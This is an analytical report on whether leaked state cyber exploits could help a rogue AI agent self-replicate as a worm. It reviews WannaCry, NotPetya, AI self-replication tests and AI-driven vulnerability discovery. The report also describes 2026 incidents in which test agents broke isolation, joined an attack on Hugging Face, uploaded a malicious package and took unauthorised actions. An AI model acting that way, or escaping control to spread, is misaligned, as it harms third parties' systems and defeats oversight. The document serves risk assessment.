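Apple has patched the flaws that Coruna exploits, so the victims are people with older software. Coruna infects phones that load a malicious page or advert. It is not a worm, and no published account describes it spreading from one phone to another, so it falls short of an elite exploit in Halstead and Righetti's sense. But it shows how quickly a high-grade exploit can pass from a surveillance firm's customer to ordinary thieves, in this case in about ten months.

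### How often do exploits leak?

There are five cases, excluding Coruna, whose origin is uncertain: the Shadow Brokers, Vault 7, Buckeye, Jian and Trenchant. If Schneier's date for the NSA theft is right, they fall within the 13 years from 2013 to 2025, or roughly one leak every two and a half years.

That figure is very uncertain. Even if the leaks were independent events with a constant rate, five in 13 years would be statistically compatible with anything from about one every eight years to almost one a year. The leaks may also not be independent, since three of the five involve tools from the same agency, and Buckeye and the Shadow Brokers could have stolen from the same badly secured server without knowing about each other.

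The count is almost certainly too low, because it includes only leaks that were discovered and made public. The CIA learned of its loss when WikiLeaks published the files, and Trenchant learned of its loss when the FBI called. A foreign intelligence service that steals an exploit and uses it sparingly may never be caught. Disclosure can also take years. Symantec reported Buckeye's 2016 activity about three years later, and Check Point reported the copying of EpMe about seven years after it happened, so some leaks from 2023 onwards have probably not been made public yet.

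However, the agencies had strong reasons to tighten their security after 2017, and no comparable mass release of American tools is publicly known since then. If they did tighten it, the old rate of leaks overstates today's risk for anything an agency keeps on its own network. But they may not have fixed everything. The CIA's investigators admitted that the agency had been too slow to add safeguards it knew it needed after breaches elsewhere in the government, and in 2020 Wyden complained that it still lagged behind on basic protections. Trenchant had a sealed-off network, but its own manager still stole code. Tighter storage also doesn't stop others from copying an exploit after it has been used.

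The number of places from which an exploit can leak may have grown. A flaw that an agency finds and keeps to itself can leak only from that agency, but one that passes from a researcher to a broker, then to a contractor, then to several allied governments is only as safe as the least secure of them. None of the cases so far involved theft by an AI agent, which would be another way for exploits to leak.

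Defenders of retention can fairly reply that most of what governments hold has never leaked, so far as anyone knows. Even the worst leaks exposed material from particular units at particular times, and many secret flaws must have become obsolete without anyone else learning of them. If an agency keeps a flaw for two years and uses it carefully, the chance that it leaks is probably small.

Thieves often take exploits in bulk. The simplified stockpile used earlier to illustrate Healey's estimate holds 58 flaws and gains 36 new ones each year, so about 420 flaws pass through it in ten years. If thieves copy the whole collection once in that time, they get 58 flaws, or 14 percent of the total. The other 86 percent would never have leaked, even though the agency lost everything it had on the day of the theft. For worms, the chance that a collection leaks while it contains an elite exploit matters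 more than the chance that any given flaw leaks.

There is very little public evidence about that chance. Only one leak, the Shadow Brokers' release of April 2017, is known to have put exploits of this kind where anyone could download them. As far as is known, Buckeye's and APT31's copies stayed with spies, and nobody outside the case knows what Williams's buyers received. All five cases involve American tools or a company supplying the US and its allies, so they are a poor guide to how well China or Russia protect their own tools.

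## What the leaked exploits did in 2017

Premise 3 is that a lack of elite exploits is the main obstacle to launching a large-scale worm. The best evidence comes from the eleven weeks after the Shadow Brokers put several such exploits online on 14 April 2017. The most important was EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a file-sharing feature of Windows. Halstead and Righetti report that about 400 million machines were vulnerable to it before Microsoft released a patch in March.

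### WannaCry

WannaCry began spreading on Friday 12 May 2017, four weeks after the leak. It encrypted the files on each computer it reached and demanded a ransom. Within about seven hours it had infected some 230,000 machines, and the number was doubling roughly every 70 minutes.

England's National Health Service (NHS) was one of the best-known victims, although the attackers had not singled it out. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of them out of devices. The other 46 reported disruption, in some cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution and gone back to pen and paper. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the total was over 19,000. Five emergency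 departments had to send some patients elsewhere.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, largely stopped the worm that evening. Before encrypting anything, WannaCry checked whether a gibberish web address existed. Hutchins registered the address for a small fee, and after that most newly infected machines kept working. Of the 34 trusts that lost access to devices, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England. NHS England thinks those regions suffered most because the worm reached them before Hutchins acted.

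US prosecutors have charged three North Koreans with making WannaCry, apparently to raise money for their government. The worm's bitcoin addresses received only about $250,000, and its makers had no way to tell which victims had paid. Nobody outside the group knows why they included a kill switch. Hutchins suspects the worm got out before it was finished, because its code contained mistakes.

### NotPetya

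NotPetya followed on 27 June. It also displayed a ransom note, but the note was probably meant to make the attack look like ordinary crime, since victims could not recover their files even if they paid. In 2020 a US grand jury indicted six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks, as CyberScoop reported in *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*.

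The NotPetya attackers got in through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that about 80 percent of Ukrainian firms used. Once inside a company, NotPetya spread across the internal network using EternalBlue and a second leaked NSA exploit. It also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to enter others, including machines that had the patch.

A Ukrainian official said that about a tenth of the country's computers failed that day and that half of those were beyond repair. The worm infected 90 percent of the computers at one Ukrainian bank and 70 percent of those at the post office. Its design confined it to the networks of organisations that used M.E.Doc, but no kill switch stopped it as one had stopped WannaCry.

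But many of those networks extended abroad. The shipping company Maersk had the program on a single computer in its Ukrainian business and nearly lost all its data worldwide. A backup survived in Ghana because the office there happened to have lost power. NotPetya also damaged Russian companies, which its makers presumably did not want. The Washington Times (2020) reported that three victims, including a FedEx subsidiary and a large US drug maker, had lost a combined total of roughly $1 billion.

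### What the worms cost

Halstead and Righetti give rough estimates of about $1 billion in damage from WannaCry and about $10 billion from NotPetya, which may make them the costliest cyberattacks ever.

The NotPetya figure has better support. CyberScoop mentions estimates of up to $10 billion worldwide, a number that had circulated since Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, gave it without any public calculation. Halstead and Righetti rely on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, the only academic estimate they found that explains its method. The study adds $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies to an estimated $7.3 billion lost by their customers. The total may be too high, because competitors may have made the sales that the crippled companies lost. It may also be too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies,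 although about three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. A cruder calculation, based on the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the worm cost the country 0.5 percent of its GDP, gives only about $2.6 billion worldwide.

Estimates of WannaCry's damage rest on much less evidence. Halstead and Righetti estimate $1 billion by scaling up one study of the NHS, which put losses in hospitals and specialist care at about £6 million. The UK health department had earlier estimated the cost to the NHS at £92 million. If the NHS's share of the global damage matched its share of the world economy, those two figures imply global damage of $4.4 billion to $68 billion. Halstead and Righetti consider $1 billion to $4 billion credible but have less confidence in this range than in their NotPetya estimate.

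They also think that worse versions of these worms, without a kill switch or a focus on Ukraine, could plausibly have done about $100 billion of damage in 2017. Their simple extrapolations run from $25 billion, which includes only the cost of replacing ruined computers, to almost $4 trillion, which assumes that WannaCry kept doubling until it had infected every vulnerable machine. They reject the top of that range because owners would have started disconnecting and patching their machines, and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its computers fail. Their final figure relies heavily on a 2019 study by the insurer Lloyd's, which modelled a comparable worm spread by email and estimated losses of $85 billion to $193 billion.

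So the $100 billion figure is a judgement based on models whose estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, and it applies to the computers of 2017. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and defences have improved since. Halstead and Righetti therefore treat damage on this scale as near the top of what a worm could do today.

### The case that exploits are the bottleneck

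Halstead and Righetti call the leak a natural experiment because it gave hackers elite exploits while leaving most other factors unchanged. Hackers had much the same skills and motives in May 2017 as in March.

Before the leak, there had been no major worm for more than eight years. Halstead and Righetti use the researcher Tom Johansmeyer's list of costly cyberattacks from 1998 to 2023, which includes 17 worms. Only two came after 2008, and both used the leaked exploits within eleven weeks of their publication. Eleven weeks is a little over 1 percent of the time from 2009 to 2025, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence.

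WannaCry shows the leak's effect more clearly than the other case. In February 2017, security researchers found an early version that could encrypt files but had no means of spreading. Three months later, after the leak, its makers had a version that spread by itself. A third worm, EternalRocks, appeared a month after the leak and used seven of the NSA's tools, but it did no deliberate damage. Its unknown author withdrew it within weeks, after press attention.

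Prices and working time also suggest that the exploit is the hard part. Brokers pay roughly $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, while software that encrypts or wipes files, comparable to what the 2017 worms carried, sells for about $1,000. NSA analysts reportedly spent almost a year on EternalBlue, but nobody has published how many analysts worked on it or how many people worked on WannaCry. Halstead and Righetti assume one to five people for each, which gives 12 to 60 person-months for EternalBlue and 3 to 25 for WannaCry. These ranges overlap, and Halstead and Righetti call the timing evidence weak.

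The natural experiment has other problems. It consists of only one leak and two worms. The NotPetya team had started work in December 2016 and may have had the exploits by February, before the public did. Russia was already attacking Ukraine by other means and had a motive with or without the leak. NotPetya also used stolen passwords and a compromised accounting program, so it might have done a lot of damage without any NSA exploit. It is hard to know how much, which matters because NotPetya accounts for most of the estimated cost of the two worms.

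It is also unclear whether the attackers lacked exploits of their own. Halstead and Righetti think Russia could probably have built some, and that North Korea was less likely to have been able to. A state with a few good exploits may prefer to save them for spying, since a worm would reveal them to everyone. The leaked ones were already public and Microsoft had patched the flaws, so there was no reason to save them. Elite exploits were scarce whether the attackers had none or were saving the few they had. But if Russia had its own, the leak gave it exploits it could use without giving up any it wanted to keep secret.

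### What experts and forecasters thought

To get other opinions, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Twenty-one people answered in mid-2025 and 17 in a second wave that winter. The second wave asked how likely different attackers were to develop an elite exploit within 12 months, assuming no further progress in AI. It then asked how likely they were to manage the rest of the work on a data-damaging worm if they already had the exploit. These are the median answers:

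| Attacker | Elite exploit: experts | Elite exploit: forecasters | Rest of the work: experts | Rest of the work: forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One professional hacker | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 7% |
| Ten experienced hackers, such as a well-known criminal group | 1% | 25% | 5% | 50% |
| A state team of 100, such as North Korea's | 27% | 70% | 55% | 95% |
| A state team of 1,000, such as Russia's | 94% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

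Both groups generally thought the exploit was harder than everything else. However, only four of the 17 respondents were experts, so one changed answer could move the experts' median a long way. The researchers recruited whichever experts were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study, and all respondents received a 16-page summary of it. Halstead and Righetti adjusted several of their own estimates to match the survey, so the similarity between their estimates and the survey's is not independent confirmation.

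The answers about the rest of the work are more relevant to the stockpile argument, because they show how much respondents thought a leaked exploit would help someone who could not have made one. The median expert gave a criminal group that already had an elite exploit only a 5 percent chance of producing a destructive worm within a year, while the median forecaster gave it 50 percent. If the experts are right, criminals who obtained an exploit would still face a second serious obstacle in turning it into a worm, and a leak would mostly help states.

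Events in 2017 fit the experts' view a little better. Anyone could download EternalBlue, yet both destructive worms came from governments, and even the North Korean one was full of mistakes. But criminals had less than a year to build their own. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worm using these exploits would have worked well for only about three months, until enough owners had installed the patch.

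### Worms without state exploits

In the early 2000s, people could launch worms without NSA exploits. Johansmeyer lists 13 worms from 1999 to 2004, several of them made by individuals. The ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 spread by email and infected about 50 million computers, roughly 200 times as many as WannaCry. It corrupted people's documents, and its author apparently released it to prove his skill. A later study estimated that it took two person-weeks of effort.

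Only five of the 17 worms on the list used what Halstead and Righetti would class as an elite exploit. One was the 2004 worm Sasser, which infected at least half a million machines. The authorities suspected that its author, too, wanted to show off. So worms did not need elite exploits at that time, though individuals could obtain them.

Halstead and Righetti attribute this to defenders closing the easier routes. From 2003 Microsoft issued patches on a regular schedule and filtered email much better, partly in response to these worms. When it made patching the default for Windows XP, the share of up-to-date users rose from 5 to 90 percent. If they are right, elite exploits became the bottleneck because the other routes got harder, and will remain so only as long as those routes stay closed.

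The list probably exaggerates the decline in worms. To qualify, an attack needed a public damage claim of more than $800 million, and many of the early claims were implausible. One source puts the damage from the 1999 Melissa worm above $1 billion, while its author's plea agreement refers to more than $80 million. Many of the largest figures came from a single security firm that kept its method secret. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the early estimates were ten or more times too high. If so, some of those worms should not be on the list. But counts of infected machines, which don't depend on damage claims, also show that large worms used to be common.

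Halstead and Righetti accept that a worm might do severe damage today without an elite exploit, by combining several weaker exploits, relying on user action, or changing its own code as it spreads. They left these possibilities out of their study, and the last is the most relevant to AI agents. According to Scientific American, researchers have already built a prototype AI-powered worm that does not depend on a single weakness, and confined it to an isolated virtual environment.

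### Unable or unwilling?

No worm since 2017 has done comparable damage. This could be because elite exploits are scarce, or because few people both have them and want to use them in a destructive worm.

The states behind the 2017 worms had reasons not to repeat them. North Korea has made far more from targeted thefts than from WannaCry, including $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. Russia hurt its own companies with NotPetya and, as far as Halstead and Righetti know, has not released another worm, even during its later war in Ukraine. Criminal groups worry about attracting attention. The Ukrainian gang behind the Conficker worm of 2008 infected about 10 million computers but never used them for a major attack, because much of the security industry was watching.

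Elite exploits have also stayed in use. Halstead and Righetti used an AI model to make a preliminary count, which nobody has checked. They found about four elite zero-days in attacks from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. Most came from the US and its allies or from companies that sell spyware. No worm like those of 2017 followed. This absence is weak evidence that exploits are scarce among states, because the states most able to launch such a worm seem not to want to.

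Individual hackers may include a million hobbyists and tens of thousands of professionals, and the survey's respondents were nearly sure that at least one of them would release a destructive worm if they could. If so, the more likely reason that none has is that none is able to. Halstead and Righetti disagree with the respondents most about criminal groups. They put the chance that at least one capable group would be willing to release such a worm in a given year at 4 percent, while the median expert put it at 60 percent and the median forecaster at 90 percent.

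Premise 3 is therefore reasonably well supported for conventional worms. An elite exploit is probably the hardest part to get, though it may not be enough for anyone other than a state. The evidence on attackers' willingness is much less useful for rogue agents. Capable attackers have mostly held back because they feared prosecution or retaliation, or had more profitable things to do, and there is little reason to expect these reasons to restrain an agent that nobody controls.

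## Whether a rogue AI agent could obtain and use state exploits

Premise 4 is that a rogue agent could get hold of state exploits and use them. To use them, the agent has to make an exploit work against real machines, and to spread, it has to set up working copies of itself on the machines it enters. Whether it can get hold of the exploits depends less on its skill than on where governments keep them and what governments allow to access them.

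None of the main published experiments gave an AI agent a state exploit. The evidence of what agents can do comes from self-copying tests, where the target was usually much easier to break into.

### Four tests of self-copying

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai asked whether systems built on freely available models could copy themselves from start to finish. *RepliBench*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the component skills separately to give early warning. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the AI also had to break into the other computer before copying anything. A month later, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) described a prototype worm that an AI agent steers in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer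 Worms*. They wanted to know whether a small, free model could run one.

| Test | Task | Supplied in advance | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pan and colleagues | Copy the whole system to a second device | Access to the device, with basic software on it | 11 of 32 systems succeeded |
| UK AISI | 20 groups of component tasks, each tested separately | Simulated outside services, such as payment firms | Best model passed the 50% mark in 15 groups |
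| Palisade Research | Break into a server and install a working AI model there | The server's address, suitable hardware and one easy flaw | 6% for a Claude model from May 2025, 81% for one from February 2026 |
| Guan and colleagues | Spread through a network of 33 machines for seven days | Tools for copying, and at least one flaw on every machine | Copies on 62% of machines, on average |

Researchers had told the AI what to do in all of these tests, so the results measure ability, not inclination. According to Palisade Research, UK AISI has not seen an AI spontaneously try to replicate itself in its tests, even though the measured ability to do so rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

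The two studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other. Pan and colleagues found that even a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) could copy itself in one try out of ten, and that a model with 123 billion could do so in seven out of ten. But RepliBench, by Black and colleagues, concluded that the leading models it tested posed no credible threat of self-replication.

But the Fudan systems already had access to the second device and to their own weights, while RepliBench also tests whether a model could obtain these for itself. Models failed the identity checks that guard access to the financial system, and they struggled to get weights past realistic security or to set up a lasting copy from scratch. The "50% mark" is also generous, because it means more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the best model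 passed this mark in only nine of the 20 task groups.

According to UK AISI, a model that fails some of the test's component tasks probably can't replicate in the wild, but a model that passes all of them might still be unable to put them together.

### From 6 to 81 percent

Palisade reports that Claude Opus 4 produced a working copy in two of 36 runs, Opus 4.5 in six of 37, and Opus 4.6 in 29 of 36. The samples are small, but the first and last results are too far apart for chance to explain. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. With refusals counted as failures, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 72 percent of runs. OpenAI's models went from zero to 33 percent over a similar period, or to 15 percent with refusals counted.

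Almost all of the improvement was in copying. The server was an easy target, and Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, already took full control of it in all 36 of its runs. But it got the model files across in only eight of them, so it could not reliably move a large model to another computer and get it to run.

The Claude and GPT models also could not copy themselves, because they have no access to their own weights. They instead installed Qwen, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. When Qwen models did the whole job and copied their own weights, the best of them succeeded in 33 percent of the runs it did not refuse. In one demonstration, it moved through a chain of machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in two hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

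A rogue agent running on a leading company's model would also have to get that model's weights, which the 81 percent figure doesn't account for. An agent running on an open-weight model doesn't have this problem, but it is usually less capable. Both kinds of model have improved since these tests, and Anthropic alone has released several stronger ones.

### What the tests left out

Every server in Palisade's tests had a simple flaw, and each one stored login details where a successful intruder would find them, which real websites rarely do. The servers had none of the usual protections, such as web application firewalls or intrusion detection software. The agent also knew which server to attack. Palisade did not test whether an agent could find machines that are reachable, exploitable and powerful enough, though it thinks this step is probably the main bottleneck to self-replication in the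 real world.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a simulator that Palisade built from its test results. In the simulation, every copy of Opus makes more copies at the speed and success rate seen in the tests, which produces 13,000 copies within twelve hours. But the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of equally weak targets, and Palisade presents the number as an upper limit.

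The prototype worm was also tested under easy conditions. Guan and colleagues ran it 15 times on a network with no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion monitoring. Every machine had a flaw, so the worm never had to find a few vulnerable machines among many secure ones. The researchers also gave it ready-made tools for copying itself, because the model often failed when it had to write its own. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88 percent of the machines it had taken over.

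Guan and colleagues call the test network a worst case because nothing separated one part of it from another, and they expect that even basic divisions would limit the worm substantially. Even without such divisions, the worm took about five days to reach half of the 33 machines. WannaCry, which had one very good exploit and no intelligence, doubled its numbers roughly every 70 minutes.

In other respects the experiment understates the danger. The model was much less capable than the best available, and small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. Only 44 percent of its individual break-in attempts worked. Most failures came from mistakes in the code it wrote after it had correctly identified the machine's weakness, and better models make fewer such mistakes. The published tests used weak defences, and this one also used a weak attacker.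 The best current models could do better or worse than this against well-defended networks.

### The need for hardware

An elite exploit can give an attacker access to more than ten million machines, but most of them could not run a capable AI model. The largest Qwen model Palisade used takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two expensive data-centre GPUs, while the smaller ones need one. Only a small share of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, although that share is growing and capable models are getting smaller. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant interviewed by Live Science, thought it was not currently feasible for something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself, because it needs so much hardware.

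The prototype worm could still copy itself to machines without a GPU, but those copies relied on others that had one. In the main experiment, the researchers simplified this by running the model on their own shared hardware. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm set up the model and a working copy of itself on a newly captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

This weakens the analogy with 2017. A conventional worm with an elite exploit gets an independent copy on each machine it enters. An AI agent with the same exploit would get only a few independent copies, and many more that stop working properly if they lose contact with those few. It could still do great damage on the machines it entered, since damaging files doesn't require a GPU, but its survival would depend on a smaller set of machines that defenders could concentrate on.

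### Using an exploit that someone else has published

The evidence closest to premise 4 comes from a small part of the worm experiment. Guan and colleagues added three machines with flaws that had become public in April and May 2026. The model's training data ended before then, so the researchers supplied published information about the flaws while the worm was running.

The worm gained full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61 percent. Two of the three flaws only give more powers to an attacker who is already on the machine, and the worm succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts with those. The third lets an attacker in from outside, as an elite exploit does, and the worm succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts with it.

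So an agent running on a small, free model can often turn published material about an unfamiliar flaw into a working attack. A finished exploit from a state stockpile would probably be easier for it to use. But the agent would have to keep the exploit working as software changed, and the experiment doesn't show whether it could.

The median expert in the survey gave a criminal group with an elite exploit only a 5 percent chance of producing a destructive worm within a year. A university team has now built a self-spreading agent without an elite exploit. This suggests that the work remaining once someone has an exploit is getting easier, which would help a rogue agent as much as a criminal. The prototype doesn't refute the experts' estimate, because it destroyed nothing and ran against undefended machines.

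### Incidents in 2026

In laboratory tests the researchers choose the targets. Several incidents in 2026 showed what agents did when they could reach real ones.

The largest was the attack on Hugging Face in July. METR found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test. It also found that about 1,200 of them made contact with one another, although they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 joined the attack. By cooperating, they did things that none could have done alone. OpenAI says the model that mainly drove the incident was an internal research prototype it did not intend to release.

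Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The cases involved seven test runs, each with a single agent working alone for 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious case, 15 outside systems installed a malicious software package that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded to a public repository. Anthropic then recreated part of the situation in a simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which UK AISI reported in August. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

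None of these incidents produced a self-sustaining population of agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were runs that OpenAI had started on its own systems, and their activity died down after many of those runs ended on 12 July. However, METR examined only the days around the attack. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its four cases and no goals beyond the assigned task. It searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for similar cases and found no others as severe.

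The incidents are more informative about agents' willingness to use exploits. These agents broke into real companies' systems because doing so seemed to help with a test, and the fear of prosecution or retaliation that restrains human attackers did not stop them. Such an agent would presumably use a leaked exploit if it had one that helped. But these agents were trying to finish a task, which rarely requires spreading to as many machines as possible. Premise 4 also requires an agent that has left its developer's computers and can keep itself running, and no such agent is publicly known.

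### Picking up a leaked exploit

A rogue agent might obtain a state exploit in three ways. It could pick up one that has already leaked, it could steal one from a government or contractor, or a state could give it exploits and then lose control of the agent.

An agent needs little more than an internet connection to obtain a leaked exploit. The Shadow Brokers' files have been public for more than nine years, and a version of the DarkSword kit reached GitHub within a week of its exposure. But most of the exploits an agent could find this way are old, and they work only on machines whose owners haven't installed the available patches. The leaked target lists were already years out of date when they appeared.

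A fresh leak of an elite exploit would be much more useful. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the exploits leaked in 2017 were of much use to a worm for roughly three months, and WannaCry appeared four weeks into that period. Guan and colleagues say their prototype can use newly published flaws within hours. An agent already loose when a leak happened could therefore use nearly all of the time before most owners patched, whereas human attackers have tended to lose the first weeks.

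To use a fresh leak of state exploits, a rogue agent would have to be active around the time of the leak. The leak of April 2017 is the only known one of this kind, so this is unlikely to happen in any particular year. It would become more likely if rogue agents could survive for years, because they would then already be active when the next big leak happened.

Many leaked exploits are never posted publicly. A rogue agent could not have downloaded the exploits that Peter Williams stole from Trenchant, or the copies that Chinese groups made of American tools.

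### Taking exploits from a government or a contractor

Most of the evidence that an AI agent could steal from a stockpile comes from one report. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic's Mythos Finds Critical Flaws in Classified US Systems* summarises an Associated Press story about a test of Anthropic's Mythos model with US intelligence agencies. Senator Mark Warner, citing the director of the NSA, told a congressional hearing that the model had needed only hours to "break into almost all of our classified systems".

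If Warner was right, the places where governments keep their exploits are poorly protected against the best AI models. But a US official told the Associated Press that the model had identified vulnerabilities without necessarily exploiting them, which would be a much weaker result. Warner was also relaying someone else's account, and the agencies have not published the test conditions.

The agencies were cooperating in this test, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent could reach those systems from outside. Classified networks normally have no connection to the internet. Trenchant's exploits left such a network only because Williams carried them out. A rogue agent on the public internet has no security clearance and cannot physically carry files out of a building. The test was also meant to find weaknesses for the agencies to fix, which should make the same systems harder to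 enter next time.

An agent that an agency or contractor already uses internally could more realistically steal exploits. Intelligence services have begun to work with models such as Mythos, and exploit developers have obvious reasons to use AI to write and maintain their code. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic began similarly, when an organisation gave its own agents a legitimate task and more access than it realised. An agent with similar access to an exploit developer's network would be in roughly Williams's position. Nobody has reported such a case, and the agent would still need a way to get the files and itself out of the organisation's network. But after Vault 7, it would be unwise to assume that every organisation with exploits would notice the theft.

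### An agent that a state has armed

A state might also build a hacking agent, supply it with exploits and then lose control of it. The agent would start with exploits for flaws that have no patch, without any need for a leak or theft.

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that states will want autonomous cyber weapons because they could coerce other countries by threatening their electricity, water or fuel supplies, and because an agent that acts by itself could retaliate even after an attack had cut off its own government. Dubber and Lazar expect states that fear falling behind to deploy these agents before testing them fully. Control might then fail during an operation, or during development if an agent escaped its test environment.

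When Dubber and Lazar wrote, there was no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They argued that AI could already handle nearly every stage of a cyberattack separately, and that the main remaining task was to join them. AI was weakest at the last stage, in which the agent must decide for itself what to do with the access it has gained.

One objection is that rogue AI agents would be too fragile, because AI models still fail in situations they were not prepared for. One reply is that computer networks are a relatively orderly environment, and that WannaCry and NotPetya together did more than $14 billion of damage without adapting. But those worms were robust because they were simple and had an excellent exploit. They are limited evidence that an agent would be robust, since an agent that has to make decisions for weeks can go wrong in many more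 ways than a program that repeats one attack.

Dubber and Lazar also doubt that a treaty could prevent these weapons. Cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state can't prove which exploits it has without making them useless. They recommend instead that states keep the technology out of the hands of proxies, avoid operations that leak offensive tools, and prepare essential services to run without computers. They give the Shadow Brokers as their example of how quickly leaked weapons spread. Their recommendations don't include disclosing more flaws.

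How soon such an agent might exist depends on what it has to do. Suppose it must plan and run a hacking campaign without supervision, at the level of ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. A rough way to estimate the date is to project when AI will be able to complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a human professional a month, or about 192 working hours. In December 2025 the best model could do this for software tasks of about six and a half hours, and that length had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would reach 192 hours near the end of 2028. For hacking tasks, the length was 80 minutes in mid-2025 and was doubling about every eight months, which gives a date in the first half of 2030.

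These dates are very approximate. Palisade Research cites a more recent doubling time of roughly four months, and at that pace the software figure would reach a month by the middle of 2027. But a 50 percent success rate is poor for an operation that a single mistake can expose. At an 80 percent success rate, the December 2025 figure drops from six and a half hours to 55 minutes. Skills such as adapting to an opponent over several months may also improve more slowly than the skills tested.

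An agent that can run a campaign will not necessarily escape its owner's control. It might do so if it pursues its goal in an unintended way, if an enemy takes it over, or if several agents interact in ways nobody foresaw. Even ordinary cyber weapons have spread further than their makers wanted. Stuxnet, for example, turned up in several countries besides Iran. But to sustain itself, an agent would also have to find its own hardware, keep to its own goals and survive while several governments tried to remove it. The first agents that can run a campaign probably could not manage that, though it may be hard to tell in advance when later ones can.

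It is also unclear how much of a stockpile such an agent would have. Every use of an exploit risks revealing it, so a spy agency has good reason to give an agent only the few that an operation needs. Dubber and Lazar think automatic retaliation would appeal most to smaller powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. Those states probably have fewer exploits to give an agent, and they may also have less to lose if it got out of control.

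An up-to-date record of the machines a state has already entered might help a rogue agent more than the state's exploits would. If Palisade is right that finding suitable machines is the main bottleneck to spreading, the record would spare the agent part of the search. But spies choose machines for the information on them, and most of those machines would not have the GPUs that an independent copy of the agent needs.

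### Which route is most likely?

A rogue agent would most probably get a state exploit by picking up one that had already leaked. People have done this repeatedly, and the prototype worm showed that an agent can use material that others have published. But software makers can patch the flaw once the exploit is public, so an agent would gain less from the stockpile this way than by any other route. The gain would be large only in the weeks after a serious leak.

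An agent armed by a state would have much better exploits, but the state would first have to build the agent, give it zero-days and lose control of it, and the agent would then have to survive on its own. All of this could happen within a few years, but there is no public sign that any of it has. An agent is least likely to get the exploits by stealing them from outside, because most are on networks it can't reach. Theft by an agent already working inside an agency or a contractor is more plausible, and will become more so as these organisations use more AI.

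Premise 4 is therefore plausible for leaked exploits and speculative for secret ones. The agents in the published tests could use a leaked exploit at least some of the time, on machines nobody was defending. To obtain exploits that are still secret, a rogue agent would almost certainly need a government or one of its suppliers to give it access to them.

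## What a stockpile would add for an agent that finds flaws itself

An agent that can't reach a government's secret exploits may not need them. Premise 5, that a rogue agent could not soon get equally good exploits by other means, has aged the worst of the six premises. In 2017, getting them by other means took months of expert work or millions of dollars. AI models now find thousands of flaws and build working exploits for some of them.

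### What AI models found in 2026

Halstead and Righetti report that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 high-severity zero-days in open-source software. Two months later Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which had found thousands more, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access so they could fix their own software first. Within weeks, they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical.

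Anthropic also publishes a tally of the candidate flaws its models find in open-source software, which had reached 37,966 by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, who had patched 629. Healey estimated in 2016 that the whole US stockpile held no more than 50 or 60 flaws, so one company's programme has confirmed about a hundred times as many in a year.

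Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in its Firefox browser in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits Mythos with 271 bugs fixed in one release, Firefox 150, and rates 180 of those as high severity. Flaws were still turning up in October, when Firefox 159 came with 167 security patches, according to Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*. These counts need some care, though, because software companies don't have to list the flaws they find themselves and Mozilla has changed how it lists its own, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) point out in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*.

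Models have also become much better at building exploits. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a set of Firefox flaws and asked for working exploits. It produced two in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, and both worked only with some of the browser's protections removed. Mythos produced 181 from the same flaws. In another test, it built demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently published Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

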